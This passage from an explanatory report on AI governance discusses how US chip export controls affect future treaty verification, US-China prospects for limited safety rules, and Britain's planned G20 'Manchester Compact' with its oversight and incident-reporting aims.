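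Export controls may preserve the American lead, but they could make a later treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can track new chips fairly easily while a few companies supply the whole world. If the controls lead China to develop a separate industry, inspectors will have to count chips in factories whose operations no foreign company knows well.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", but he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. These two statements leave room for limited rules agreed directly between the US and China, but not for a global body like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

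### Britain's attempt at a wider agreement

Britain wants to bring in more countries. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes members will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government is putting an international agreement ahead of a British law on AI.

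10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

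These aims are easier to agree on because they are close to what the leading companies already say they accept. They don't limit training, chips or research, so a state could sign the compact and keep racing. The standards could still matter later, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure what a model can do. Britain also has expertise to offer. AP reports that its AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year.

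Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has welcomed the initiative, according to El Balad. But few people know what form the compact will take, and it would need American and Chinese approval, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of a Politico article. Burnham will probably avoid any big move in Miami and start private talks instead. One person familiar with the British discussions suggests something like a "coalition of the willing", in which countries that want an agreement go ahead first.

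Such a coalition couldn't stop either superpower from training a model, but it could have some influence over chips, because Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands all supply the industry that makes them. If those countries kept a shared register of the chipmaking equipment and components they export, inspectors would have a starting point once Washington and Beijing were ready to let them in.
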